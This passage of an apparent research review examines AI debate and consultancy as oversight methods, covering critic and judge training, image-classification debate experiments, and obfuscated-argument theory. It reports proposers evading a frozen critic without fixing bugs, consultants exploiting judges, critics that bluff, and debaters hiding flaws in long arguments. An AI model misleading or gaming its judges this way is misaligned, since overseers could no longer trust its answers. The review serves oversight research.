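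The correct value is 5. The walk reaches the first leaf in one step and needs four more, on average, to reach the other. The formula was wrong, but so was the calculation that persuaded the judge. Had the formula given 5, the same critique would have contradicted a correct result. This is only one transcript. In a separate test on LiveCodeBench, letting the judge reason before answering barely changed the overall results.

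### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic is usually enough. This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found that frozen critics did no better than no critic, but the disagreement has several possible explanations.

A proposer can learn what a particular critic tends to miss if it is trained, but not through best-of-N selection, which starts afresh on each question. Wu and colleagues saw a proposer do this when they froze the critic in their programming experiment. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds of training, while a critic trained alongside the proposer stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the proposer avoided them by simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs.

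The effect on final performance was smaller. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the model scored 92.1% with a frozen critic and 93.3% with a trained one, a difference of two problems. On biographies, the share of correct statements was slightly higher with the frozen critic (82.5% against 81.7%). But the model achieved this by making fewer statements per biography, about 22 compared with 26 when the critic was trained, and it gave fewer correct statements in total.

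Another reason may be that the unoptimised critic in Arcadia Alignment's calculation was better than a single prompted critic. Each answer's score was an average over 50 critiques, so one poor critique of a right answer had little effect on its score. In the main training runs of Kenton and colleagues, each solution received only one critique. If the judge's score varies between critiques with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 50 independent critiques has a standard deviation of only about 0.04. A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post reported that averaging the extra critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging ones had little effect, except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal. A developer who froze the critic but sampled only one critique per answer might therefore lose much of the benefit.

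The tasks also differ. A critic can sometimes show that a program is wrong with one failing input, and a prompted model can often find such an input without being trained to. On competition mathematics, a critic may have to locate a faulty step and explain it to a judge that struggles with the problem, so training can probably improve the critic more.

The first reason seems the most important for long training runs, because it predicts that a frozen critic will work at first and then lose its value as the proposer adapts. Arcadia Alignment's method could not have detected that decline. But there is little evidence that training the critic solves the problem. Kenton and colleagues' frozen-critic runs were preliminary, Wu and colleagues had a validator that could check the critic's claims, and Wells and colleagues found that a critic trained against a weak judge learned to bluff. There is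 a stronger case for including a critic than for rewarding it whenever the judge rejects an answer.

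## Frozen judges and trained judges

In most of the experiments so far, the judge had no training on the debates or consultancies it had to decide. Debate's advantage under optimisation pressure might therefore come from the judge's inexperience. A judge that had learned how consultants choose their evidence might resist them without an opponent's help. Researchers can test this with little compute on simple image tasks, where they can find the most persuasive evidence by exact search and retrain the judge as often as needed.

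### The 2018 image experiment

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small classifier to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, then froze it and used it as the judge. Two agents saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport their values. The winner was the agent whose digit the judge then gave the higher probability.

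With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With debate, the correct digit beat all nine possible lies on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name a digit in advance. Without that rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the six-pixel debate result fell to 74.4%.

The experiment had no consultancy condition, so it shows that evidence chosen by two opponents is better than random evidence, but not that the opponent was needed. Irving and colleagues deliberately froze the judge. They thought training it together with the agents would be a particularly bad test of debate, because that training requires knowing the right answers and debate is supposed to work without them.

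### The 2026 version

In August 2026, another group published a version that added consultancy, varied the agents' strength, and compared frozen judges with trained ones. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge only four, which allows 58,905 selections. The judge was again a small neural network trained on random selections.

In consultancy, the agent names a class, such as a digit, and reveals four cells to support it. In debate, a proposer names a class, then the proposer and a critic choose two cells each. They take turns revealing these cells, either two per turn over two turns or one per turn over four.

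The images came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The researchers also made a *whitened* version of each dataset by removing simple statistical differences between classes, so that a linear classifier could do no better than chance.

Four cells are enough for the judge to classify an image accurately if an agent chooses them well. The researchers tested an agent that always supported the prediction of a classifier with access to the full image. On every dataset, the judge's accuracy came within 2.3 percentage points of the classifier's. A good protocol therefore has to give the agents an incentive to choose such cells.

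The researchers tried three scoring rules for debate. Let *a* be the proposer's class, *b* a rival class named by the critic, and *J*(*c*) the probability the judge assigns to class *c* after seeing the four cells.

- **Critic only.** The critic names no class. The proposer tries to raise *J*(*a*) and the critic tries to lower it.
- **Early rival.** The critic names *b* before any cells are revealed. The proposer tries to raise *J*(*a*) − *J*(*b*) and the critic tries to lower it.
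- **Late rival.** The payoff is also *J*(*a*) − *J*(*b*), but the critic names *b* only after seeing all four cells.

The critic-only rule makes criticism easy, since the critic never has to defend an alternative. Under the early-rival rule, if the proposer's class is likely to win, the critic's best choice is to name the same class. The payoff is then zero whatever the cells show, so neither player has a reason to reveal anything useful. Under the late-rival rule, the critic has to choose its cells before it knows whether a rival class can win, so both players still have a reason to choose carefully.

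### Strong agents and random evidence

The researchers varied the agents' strength against the frozen judge by using quantilisers, which choose at random from the highest-ranked options. For each class, the consultant ranks all 58,905 selections by how strongly they make the judge believe in that class. It names the class whose top *k* selections have the highest average score, then shows one of those selections at random. In debate, each player chooses at random from the top *k* moves available at each turn. The researchers calculated the exact value of every move by working backwards from the end of the game.

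At *k* = 1, the agents are at full strength and always make the best move. At the largest *k*, they choose cells completely at random, and the consultant names the class with the highest probability when the judge's verdicts are averaged over all possible selections. This amounts to an *ensemble*, a classifier that combines many separate judgements. It is much more accurate than the judge's verdict on a single random selection, because the judge makes different mistakes on different selections.

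For example, suppose an image shows a 4 and there are only three possible selections of cells. The judge's probabilities for these selections are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.15 for a 4, and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.80 for a 9. The average is 0.48 for a 4 and 0.43 for a 9, so a consultant that chooses cells at random correctly names a 4. A full-strength consultant compares the highest probability for each digit, 0.70 and 0.80, and wrongly names a 9.

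### Results with a frozen judge

The table gives answer accuracy for the ensemble and for full-strength agents under each protocol. The debates have four turns and use the critic-only rule, as did all debates with a frozen judge. The first column shows how often the judge recognises an image from one random selection.

| Images | One random selection | Ensemble | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
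| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the consultant grew stronger, its answers became less accurate on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate's accuracy ended between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting level. At full strength, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than consultancy.

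In consultancy, judge accuracy fell most on the whitened images. Whitening applies a different transformation to each class, so it may leave artificial traces that reveal the class. This could explain why the classifier that saw full images was right on 97.0% of whitened FashionMNIST images but only 90.5% of ordinary ones. On the three unaltered datasets, judge accuracy fell by 3.1 to 8.2 points.

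Debate's advantage almost disappeared when each protocol ran at its best strength. Debate between equally strong players then beat the ensemble by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets. Consultancy matched the ensemble's accuracy by choosing cells at random. Averaging the judge's verdicts doesn't require every selection. In a related run on whitened FashionMNIST, averaging over 256 random selections came within about 0.2 points of averaging over all of them.

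Judge accuracy here means how often the judge's own top class, based on the four cells it saw, was correct. On five of the six datasets, it rose as the consultant found more informative cells, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge. It peaked 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. On ordinary MNIST, it kept rising up to full strength. At each protocol's best strength, the judge was more accurate with consultancy on four datasets and with debate on the other two, where debate led by at most 1.2 points.

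A critic stronger than the proposer made the proposer's answers slightly more accurate on nearly all datasets, but it made the judge less accurate because more of the cells the judge saw were misleading. Similarly, when Wells and colleagues trained language models on mathematics, answers improved while the critic misled the judge.

### Results with a trained judge

The researchers then trained a separate judge for each protocol. At every step, the agents chose their best moves against the current judge, and the researchers adjusted the judge slightly towards the true class. The judge therefore learned from cells that agents had chosen to persuade it, unlike in its original training.

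Exact search would have been too slow with a judge that kept changing, so the agents searched samples. Each protocol had a budget of 1,296 judge evaluations per image. The consultant compared 1,296 selections. In two-turn debates, the proposer considered 36 pairs of cells and the critic 36 replies to each. In four-turn debates, the players considered six cells at each turn.

For every debate judge, the researchers trained a control judge that saw the cells chosen in debate in shuffled order, so it couldn't distinguish one player's cells from the other's. If debate helps because the judge can use the fact that an opponent chose some of the evidence, the control should do worse.

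The table shows MNIST results for judges that could and could not see which class the proposer had named. The values in the last two columns are also within about 0.1 points of answer accuracy, because judges that saw the claim almost always adopted it.

| Format | Claim hidden: judge accuracy | Claim hidden: shuffled control | Claim hidden: answer accuracy | Claim shown: judge accuracy | Claim shown: shuffled control |
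|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | – | 94.4% | – |
| Critic only, two turns | 92.3% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Critic only, four turns | 85.2% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 88.9% | 87.9% |
| Early rival, two turns | 58.4% | 57.9% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Early rival, four turns | 58.6% | 57.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| Late rival, two turns | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |
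| Late rival, four turns | 81.4% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

No form of debate meaningfully beat consultancy. Debate's largest leads in answer accuracy were 0.8 points on whitened FashionMNIST, using two turns and an early rival, and about one point in a smaller run on CIFAR-10, using two turns and a late rival. The researchers estimate that the CIFAR-10 difference isn't statistically significant. There was room for a much larger lead on whitened FashionMNIST, where consultancy reached 75.5% and a classifier with the full image reached 97.0%.

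With the claim hidden, the early-rival rule failed as expected. The players often named the same class and stopped choosing informative cells, so the judge was no more accurate than with random cells. Under the other two rules, judges that knew who had revealed each cell were up to 11.5 points more accurate than the controls. But this knowledge may only have helped them guess which class the proposer had named. When the judge could see the claim, the difference between debate judges and controls mostly disappeared. The judges in the two conditions had somewhat different architectures, so comparisons between conditions are less reliable than comparisons within one.

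Judges that saw the claim learned mostly to trust it. This didn't make lying advantageous, because judges lost accuracy in training whenever they believed a false claim that the cells could have disproved. They therefore learned to doubt the kinds of claim they could disprove.

Training the judge also seems to have changed the effect of optimisation pressure. In the runs behind the CIFAR-10 comparison, the researchers trained separate judges against consultants that searched more or fewer selections. Increasing the search from 324 selections to 1,296 raised answer accuracy from 73.6% to 76.6% on whitened FashionMNIST, and increasing it from 144 to 1,296 raised accuracy from 44.9% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10. With a frozen judge, stronger consultants had lowered accuracy. However, each judge trained against a consultant of the strength it would later face, so these results don't show how accurate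 it would be against a stronger one.

The sampled search also put less pressure on trained judges than the exact search put on frozen ones, because it covered 1,296 selections, about 2% of the total. The sampling may explain why four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates with trained judges, a result the researchers couldn't account for. With exact search and a frozen judge, accuracy was slightly higher with four turns than with two on every dataset.

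### Training the judge on the wrong question

The judges in these results gave a probability for each of the ten classes. In an earlier attempt, the researchers had trained judges only to say whether the proposer's claim was correct. Answer accuracy collapsed to between 9.8% and 10.3%, about chance, with ten of the thirteen judges, and reached at most 20.4% with the other three, even though the judges' training error fell steadily.

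A likely reason is that a judge of this kind can do well without helping anyone find the right answer. If proposers name classes at random, 90% of their claims are wrong, so a judge that rejects every claim is right 90% of the time. Proposers then gain nothing by naming the correct class. A judge that has to name the class itself can't do well by rejecting every claim.

This matters for debates between a proposer and a critic about mathematics or programs, where the judge only accepts or rejects an answer. The researchers suggest asking for the probability that each debater's answer is correct. They don't know how to train a judge on the full range of answers when a question is open-ended or has thousands of possible answers.

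### The opponent as a restraint

The researchers conclude that against a frozen judge, the critic helps mainly by keeping the proposer from using the rare selections that fool the judge, and that the exchange itself adds little. In support, debate had only a small advantage over the ensemble, and its lead disappeared once judges had learned from selected evidence. If they are right, debate's advantage in this setting depended on an untrained judge, and limiting the consultant's strength would achieve nearly as much.

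In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied a decision-maker who relies on verifiable information from people who want to influence the decision. They found that competition between these people may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is well informed and understands their motives. If the decision-maker is less sophisticated, competition isn't always enough, but it can compensate when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The revealed cells are verifiable because an agent can hide a cell but can't alter it. The trained judge resembles the sophisticated decision-maker, while the frozen judge needs the opponent because it resembles the less sophisticated one.

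The restraint explanation also fits Kenton and colleagues' training on mathematics problems, where debate's main benefit was that accuracy didn't fall after its peak. A developer without known answers can't find a consultant's best strength. Restraint is still valuable in that case, because debate's results in the image experiment depended much less on the agents' strength.

### How far the image result extends

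Several features of the image experiment made it hard for debate to show any further benefit. One was that the judges were very small networks, which may have been unable to use information about who chose which cells. A larger judge might learn, for example, that a critic with a strong reply would have used it.

Random evidence was also unusually informative. Most parts of a handwritten 4 look at least a little like parts of a 4, so averaging over random cells usually leads to the right answer. Random lines from a long story would rarely answer a question about its plot, so in the experiments with hidden stories, they would probably leave the judge little better off than no evidence. An opponent who finds the decisive passage would then do much more than restrain the other side.

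Debate also had a handicap, because the critic chose half of the evidence. All four cells supported the named class in consultancy, but in a critic-only debate the critic used two of them to make that class look unlikely, whether or not it was correct. The handicap mainly affects judge accuracy, since the proposer considers how the whole game will go before naming its class. The researchers defend the equal budget by arguing that a good protocol should do better with the same amount of information, but they suggest giving the proposer three cells and the critic one in a future test.

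The agents couldn't make arguments either. As a limited step towards argument, the researchers let an agent attach one of two symbols to each cell it revealed. The symbols had no meaning at first, but the judge could learn to interpret them during training. Across three formats and two datasets, the change in judge accuracy ranged from a fall of about 1.0 point to a rise of 0.3 points. In debates, the proposer's symbols mostly repeated its claim, which the judge could already see.

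This is weak evidence about arguments in ordinary language, because four symbols can't convey why a step in a proof is wrong. Arguments are most useful to a judge that has the evidence but can't work out what follows from it, whereas the image judge struggled mainly because it saw too little. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the complexity-theory case for debate, which concerns judges with limited computing power.

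### Training language-model judges

Language-model judges are harder to classify as trained or untrained. Their training data includes many arguments, and a developer can give them instructions that explain how a debate works and what each side's goal is. But unless they have been trained on debates between the models they will judge, they may not recognise those models' particular tricks.

Training the judge seems to help against simple tricks. According to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, debaters in early runs learned stylistic habits that the judge favoured. For instance, a debater defending a wrong answer would begin by saying that the other answer might appear correct at first glance. Training the judge alongside the debaters solved this. The judge with the most training also lost less accuracy when one debater was stronger than the other.

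In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained both the judge and the model helping it, and compared several protocols. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with help from GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. They fine-tuned both models over eight rounds, using transcripts from earlier rounds.

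Every protocol was modestly more accurate than a judge trained alone. In the two best protocols, the judge questioned either one model or two models that couldn't communicate with each other, and each protocol improved accuracy by around 11%. The models' objective was always to get the judge to accept the program, so these protocols are closer to consultancy than to debate. Like the image experiment, these results suggest that a trained judge may not need a model arguing the other side, although Hammond and Adam-Day didn't vary optimisation pressure separately.

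Debate's result was partly due to the training method. The debate judge accepted too few programs from the start, so it produced few examples of correct acceptance. Training made this worse because it used only transcripts in which the judge had been right. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the judge's verdict with the true answer in some transcripts. This had little effect on average accuracy under the interactive protocols, but under all of them, the judge got fewer programs wrong in all ten attempts. Debate did particularly well on this measure.

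### Where the right answers would come from

All these methods need questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues kept known answers out of training because a developer who had them could reward correct answers directly and wouldn't need a judge. A trained judge is therefore useful only if what it learns on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes a test of this. Researchers would train a judge and debaters together on several tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and continue training the debaters on a new task. They would know the answers to the new task but use them only to measure accuracy. Freezing the judge would again give the debaters a fixed target, so the test would also show whether a judge's experience protects it from tricks it hasn't seen.

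Another option is to keep correcting the judge while the models train. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than this to keep working as models improve, because it uses the stronger model's abilities to help the judge. They didn't compare the two in an experiment.

People can also learn from practice. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges learned the correct answer after every session. The researchers were interested in how standards for judging and arguing develop over many debates. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this kind of experiment, describes such feedback as training the human judge as far as an annotator can be trained. Irving and colleagues suggested other measures, including better instructions, majority votes, giving more weight to people who judge well, and identifying the kinds of question people can't judge reliably.

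None of this compares to the training in the image experiment, where the judge adapted after every batch of games. People learn from far fewer examples, and they can't read every transcript in a long training run. Developers would more likely train a model to imitate human judges, as Arnesen and colleagues did when they calibrated their judge on human verdicts. Such a model can lose some of its own biases, but it will also learn people's consistent mistakes.

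## Arguments the judge cannot check

In the experiments so far, the judge could take in everything the models presented. A much stronger model may have reasons for its answer that would take thousands of steps to explain to a weaker judge. There are theoretical arguments that stronger debaters would make the judge more accurate in such cases, and others that they would eventually make it less accurate.

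### What an opponent adds in theory

Irving and colleagues made the optimistic case by modelling the human judge as a computer program that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time may grow like a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*², but not like 2^*n*. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The theory describes which questions this weak judge can settle with the debaters' help.

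If one model makes a single written case and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions in the class *NP*, where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. For example, a completed Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. This setup corresponds to consultancy with one speech and no questions.

If two models take turns, the judge can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes NP and also problems that look far harder, such as who would win a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play. A written proof that White wins would need a reply to every possible move by Black. If two perfect players play one game instead, the judge only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

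In symbols, a single model has to find a statement *x* that makes the judge's test *H*(*q*, *x*) come out true for the question *q*. In a debate, the first model wins if

there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) is true.

Each "for every" represents a turn by the opponent, who will use the best available objection. With polynomially many turns, statements of this form can express every problem in PSPACE.

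One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰, or about a billion, and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, either the count for at least one half is also wrong or the two counts don't add up to the total. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime. Alice can't win with a false total if Bob always picks a half with a wrong count.

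### What the theory assumes

The prime-counting debate depends on optimal play, so Bob has to know which half is wrong every time. The running time of the fastest prime-counting method that Irving and colleagues cite grows roughly as 2^(*n*/2). The theorem applies only to perfect play, so it doesn't imply that accuracy rises steadily as debaters approach it. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal debaters would be honest too, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

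The theory also assumes that the judge's only weakness is a lack of computing power. A program that tests for primes, for example, is not affected by harsh language. Irving and colleagues suggested that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, which people may or may not reach.

Debate requires every dispute to narrow to one step that the judge can check. This works for arithmetic and games, but Irving and colleagues were less sure it works for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

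In theory, consultancy can also settle any question in PSPACE if the judge can put random questions to the model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this result fails when the answer depends on a "black box" such as human judgement, which the models can consult but can't write out as a program. The theoretical case for adding an opponent is therefore strongest for questions that depend on human judgement.

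### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described how a dishonest debater can break the narrowing process with an *obfuscated argument*. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a mistake but neither knows where.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number chosen to be hard to factor. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest one.

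They also gave a general recipe. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, only the second claim is false, and if A is false, only the first is, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. The debater doesn't need to know which claim is false. Splitting each claim again in a similar way gives four claims, then eight, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

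Suppose an argument needs all 1,000 of its steps to be true, but one is false. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. The judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and checks some steps at random.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw, if there is one | Probability that the argument is sound if the judge finds no flaw |
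|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 900 | 90% | 90.9% |

Debate is supposed to do better than random checks by letting the opponent choose where to look. If the debaters split the argument into ten parts, then split the chosen part into ten, and do so once more, the opponent must choose correctly three times to reach the false step. An opponent who picks the right part 90% of the time will find the false step in 73% of debates. One who picks it half the time will find it in 12.5%, and one who guesses at random will find it in 0.1%.

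The judge can't solve the problem by siding with whoever objects, because a dishonest critic of a sound argument can also say that there must be a mistake somewhere among the 1,000 steps. Rejecting every long argument that the judge can't check would stop the deception, but it would also rule out the sound ones.

Barnes and Christiano encountered arguments that judges could not check in debates between people about physics questions. They had screened the judges for attentiveness and critical reasoning, and had changed the rules to stop evasion and ambiguity. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments were also long. In two examples, less than half of the honest argument took about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side. These examples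 come from a few skilled debaters, so they don't show how often the tactic would succeed.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, debate can reliably settle only questions in *MA*, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. Debate would then lose most of its theoretical advantage over a single written case.

### Why accuracy could rise and then fall

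Arnesen and colleagues expected better debaters to make judges more accurate, as long as the debaters became better at refuting arguments as quickly as they became better at making them. Obfuscation could violate that condition even if both skills improve, because a debater can get very good at finding ordinary mistakes and still be unable to find a deliberately hidden one.

A simple model shows what this would do to accuracy. Let *g* be the share of ordinary flawed arguments that the honest debater can refute, and *w* the share of dishonest arguments that are obfuscated. Suppose the judge is right whenever the honest debater finds the flaw and otherwise tosses a coin. Then

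judge accuracy = ½ + ½*g*(1 − *w*).

| Stage of optimisation | *g* | *w* | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 86% |
| Late | 95% | 60% | 69% |

The figures are invented, but the shape follows from the formula. Accuracy rises while *g* grows proportionally faster than 1 − *w* shrinks. Since *g* can't exceed 100%, its growth must eventually slow. If obfuscation is still spreading at that point, accuracy falls.

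Training would reward obfuscated arguments, because a debater defending a wrong answer wins half the time with one and hardly ever with an argument its opponent can refute. If right answers need equally long arguments, and the judge guesses at random on those too, a model that chooses its own answer would gain nothing by choosing the right one.

The prediction fails if obfuscated arguments are hard to build for most questions. Barnes later thought it plausible that the general recipe for building them wouldn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Most questions might also have a short, robust argument for the right answer.

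A rise and fall in accuracy would not by itself show that obfuscation caused it. Kenton and colleagues saw answer accuracy rise and then fall without any opponent, because the proposer learned to exploit the judge. In other experiments, critics misled judges with unfounded criticism. Obfuscation is a different problem because it would defeat even a judge who never misjudged a single step.

### Writing out the whole argument

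*Doubly-efficient debate*, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids hidden flaws by making the first debater write out every step in a form that a person could check. The second debater disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human judgements are consistent, the judge needs the same number of them however long the argument is.

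In the 1,000-step example, the honest debater can read all the steps and point to the false one. The trick with RSA-2048 no longer works because a person couldn't check the step "there are no factors below X", so the dishonest debater would have to write out a proof of it.

People often disagree about a step in an argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed judgements that vary at random. For example, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning might predict that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If the opponent disputes the prediction, the judge asks enough people to check whether it is about right.

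This version works well only if small errors don't add up. Let *K* measure how sensitive the conclusion is, so that changing every judgement's probability by up to *δ* changes the conclusion's probability by less than *Kδ*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². If 1,000 steps must all hold, *K* can be around 1,000, so *K*² is a million, far more than the 1,000 judgements needed to check every step once. Even at *K* = 1, the published protocol requires more than eight million judgements of the disputed step. That number is set by what the proof needs, and a practical version would need far fewer.

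The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some kinds of step.

A more basic limit is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation that is short for an AI model can be far too long to write out in steps a person can check. Barnes and Christiano had made a similar point about human experts, who can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to give an argument that a layperson could verify. For such questions, debaters would again have to explore only part of the argument, so flaws could stay hidden in the rest.

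### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol for arguments too long to write out. The honest side only has to give reasonable probabilities for where the flaw might be, and no longer has to find it.

The *prover* begins by answering a yes-or-no question, and the *estimator* gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

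1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together decide whether it is true.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's reward is the opposite.
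5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the claim directly. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so that an honest prover can make up for earlier losses once the estimator's errors become apparent.

Suppose a dishonest prover uses the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, splitting it into ten parts at each level. The estimator gives the whole argument a 0% chance of being sound. Its estimates for the first ten parts assume that exactly one is flawed and that the flaw is equally likely to be in any of them, so each part gets a 90% chance of being sound. At the next level each smaller part gets 99%, and each single step gets 99.9%. These estimates are consistent with one another, so the prover can't expect to gain from steps 1 to 4.

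When a person checks one step, the prover might say that 99.9% was too low. It would then gain 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and lose 0.999 in the remaining case, for an average of zero. The dishonest prover therefore gains nothing from hiding the flaw, even though nobody has found it.

If all 1,000 steps are sound and the estimator lies by giving the same figures, the honest prover receives an average reward of 0.001. Honesty is still rewarded, but detecting the difference in training would take around 1,000 debates, which is no better than checking steps at random.

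### Stable and unstable arguments

The protocol is more useful when an argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in its subclaims rarely change the conclusion. An argument has stability *ρ* if its conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε* when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*. If ten subclaims must all hold, *ρ* is 10. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, overturning it means discrediting a quarter of the supportive studies, so *ρ* is 4.

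The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like *ρ* to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 1,000 debates for *ρ* = 10 and 64 for *ρ* = 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest this kind of debate for uncertain evidence, and machine-checked proofs for mathematics. If a prover has the right answer but only an unstable argument for it, the protocol tends to reject the answer.

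Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can give probabilities that the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. But the estimator's required size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. Their proof builds the estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it. The July 2026 version of the paper changes the definition of stability to correct an error in the original main theorem.

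In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the original version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that many independent pieces of evidence are enough to make an argument stable. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a person could tell that it is independent. In the comments on their post, Barnes praised the technical work but said that the protocol doesn't solve the original physics examples. Those examples were about telling sound but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones, which the protocol can't do.

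Irving added that the estimator needs all the knowledge the prover has. This is plausible when both are copies of one model, but a stronger prover might hide flaws in ways a weaker estimator couldn't predict. As in doubly-efficient debate, the person's final judgement also has to be reliable.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether language models could learn the prover and estimator roles. Each debate started with the claim that a particular answer to a QuALITY question was correct. The prover and estimator began as copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge. They checked each final claim several times, and a majority vote decided the result.

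The estimator trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts. The prover trained every five batches, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and rewards that encouraged it to expose bad estimates and reach correct answers. The main run lasted up to 100 batches.

Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days.

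In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the story. Guan and Hou conclude that several of the theory's assumptions failed: the estimator wasn't calibrated, the subclaims weren't stable, the prover didn't learn to respond to the estimator, and the final checks were noisy.

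They interpret this as a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not just a result of using small models. The experiment is too limited to establish that. The prover was updated once every five batches, or about 20 times over 100 batches, and the almost flat KL divergence suggests that these updates barely changed it. The result shows that this training set-up failed, but it is little evidence of what a strongly optimised prover would do.

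The experiment also couldn't test the protocol's main purpose. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing power, and they didn't plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation.

No published language-model experiment appears to show obfuscated arguments emerging under training. The main evidence that debaters will use them comes from Barnes and Christiano's human debates. The lack of a language-model example is only weakly reassuring, because most debate experiments have used short speeches, which leave little room to hide a flaw, and refutation has so far contributed little to the judge's accuracy. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving said that the experiments since 2020 had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem.

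## Experiments that could separate the explanations

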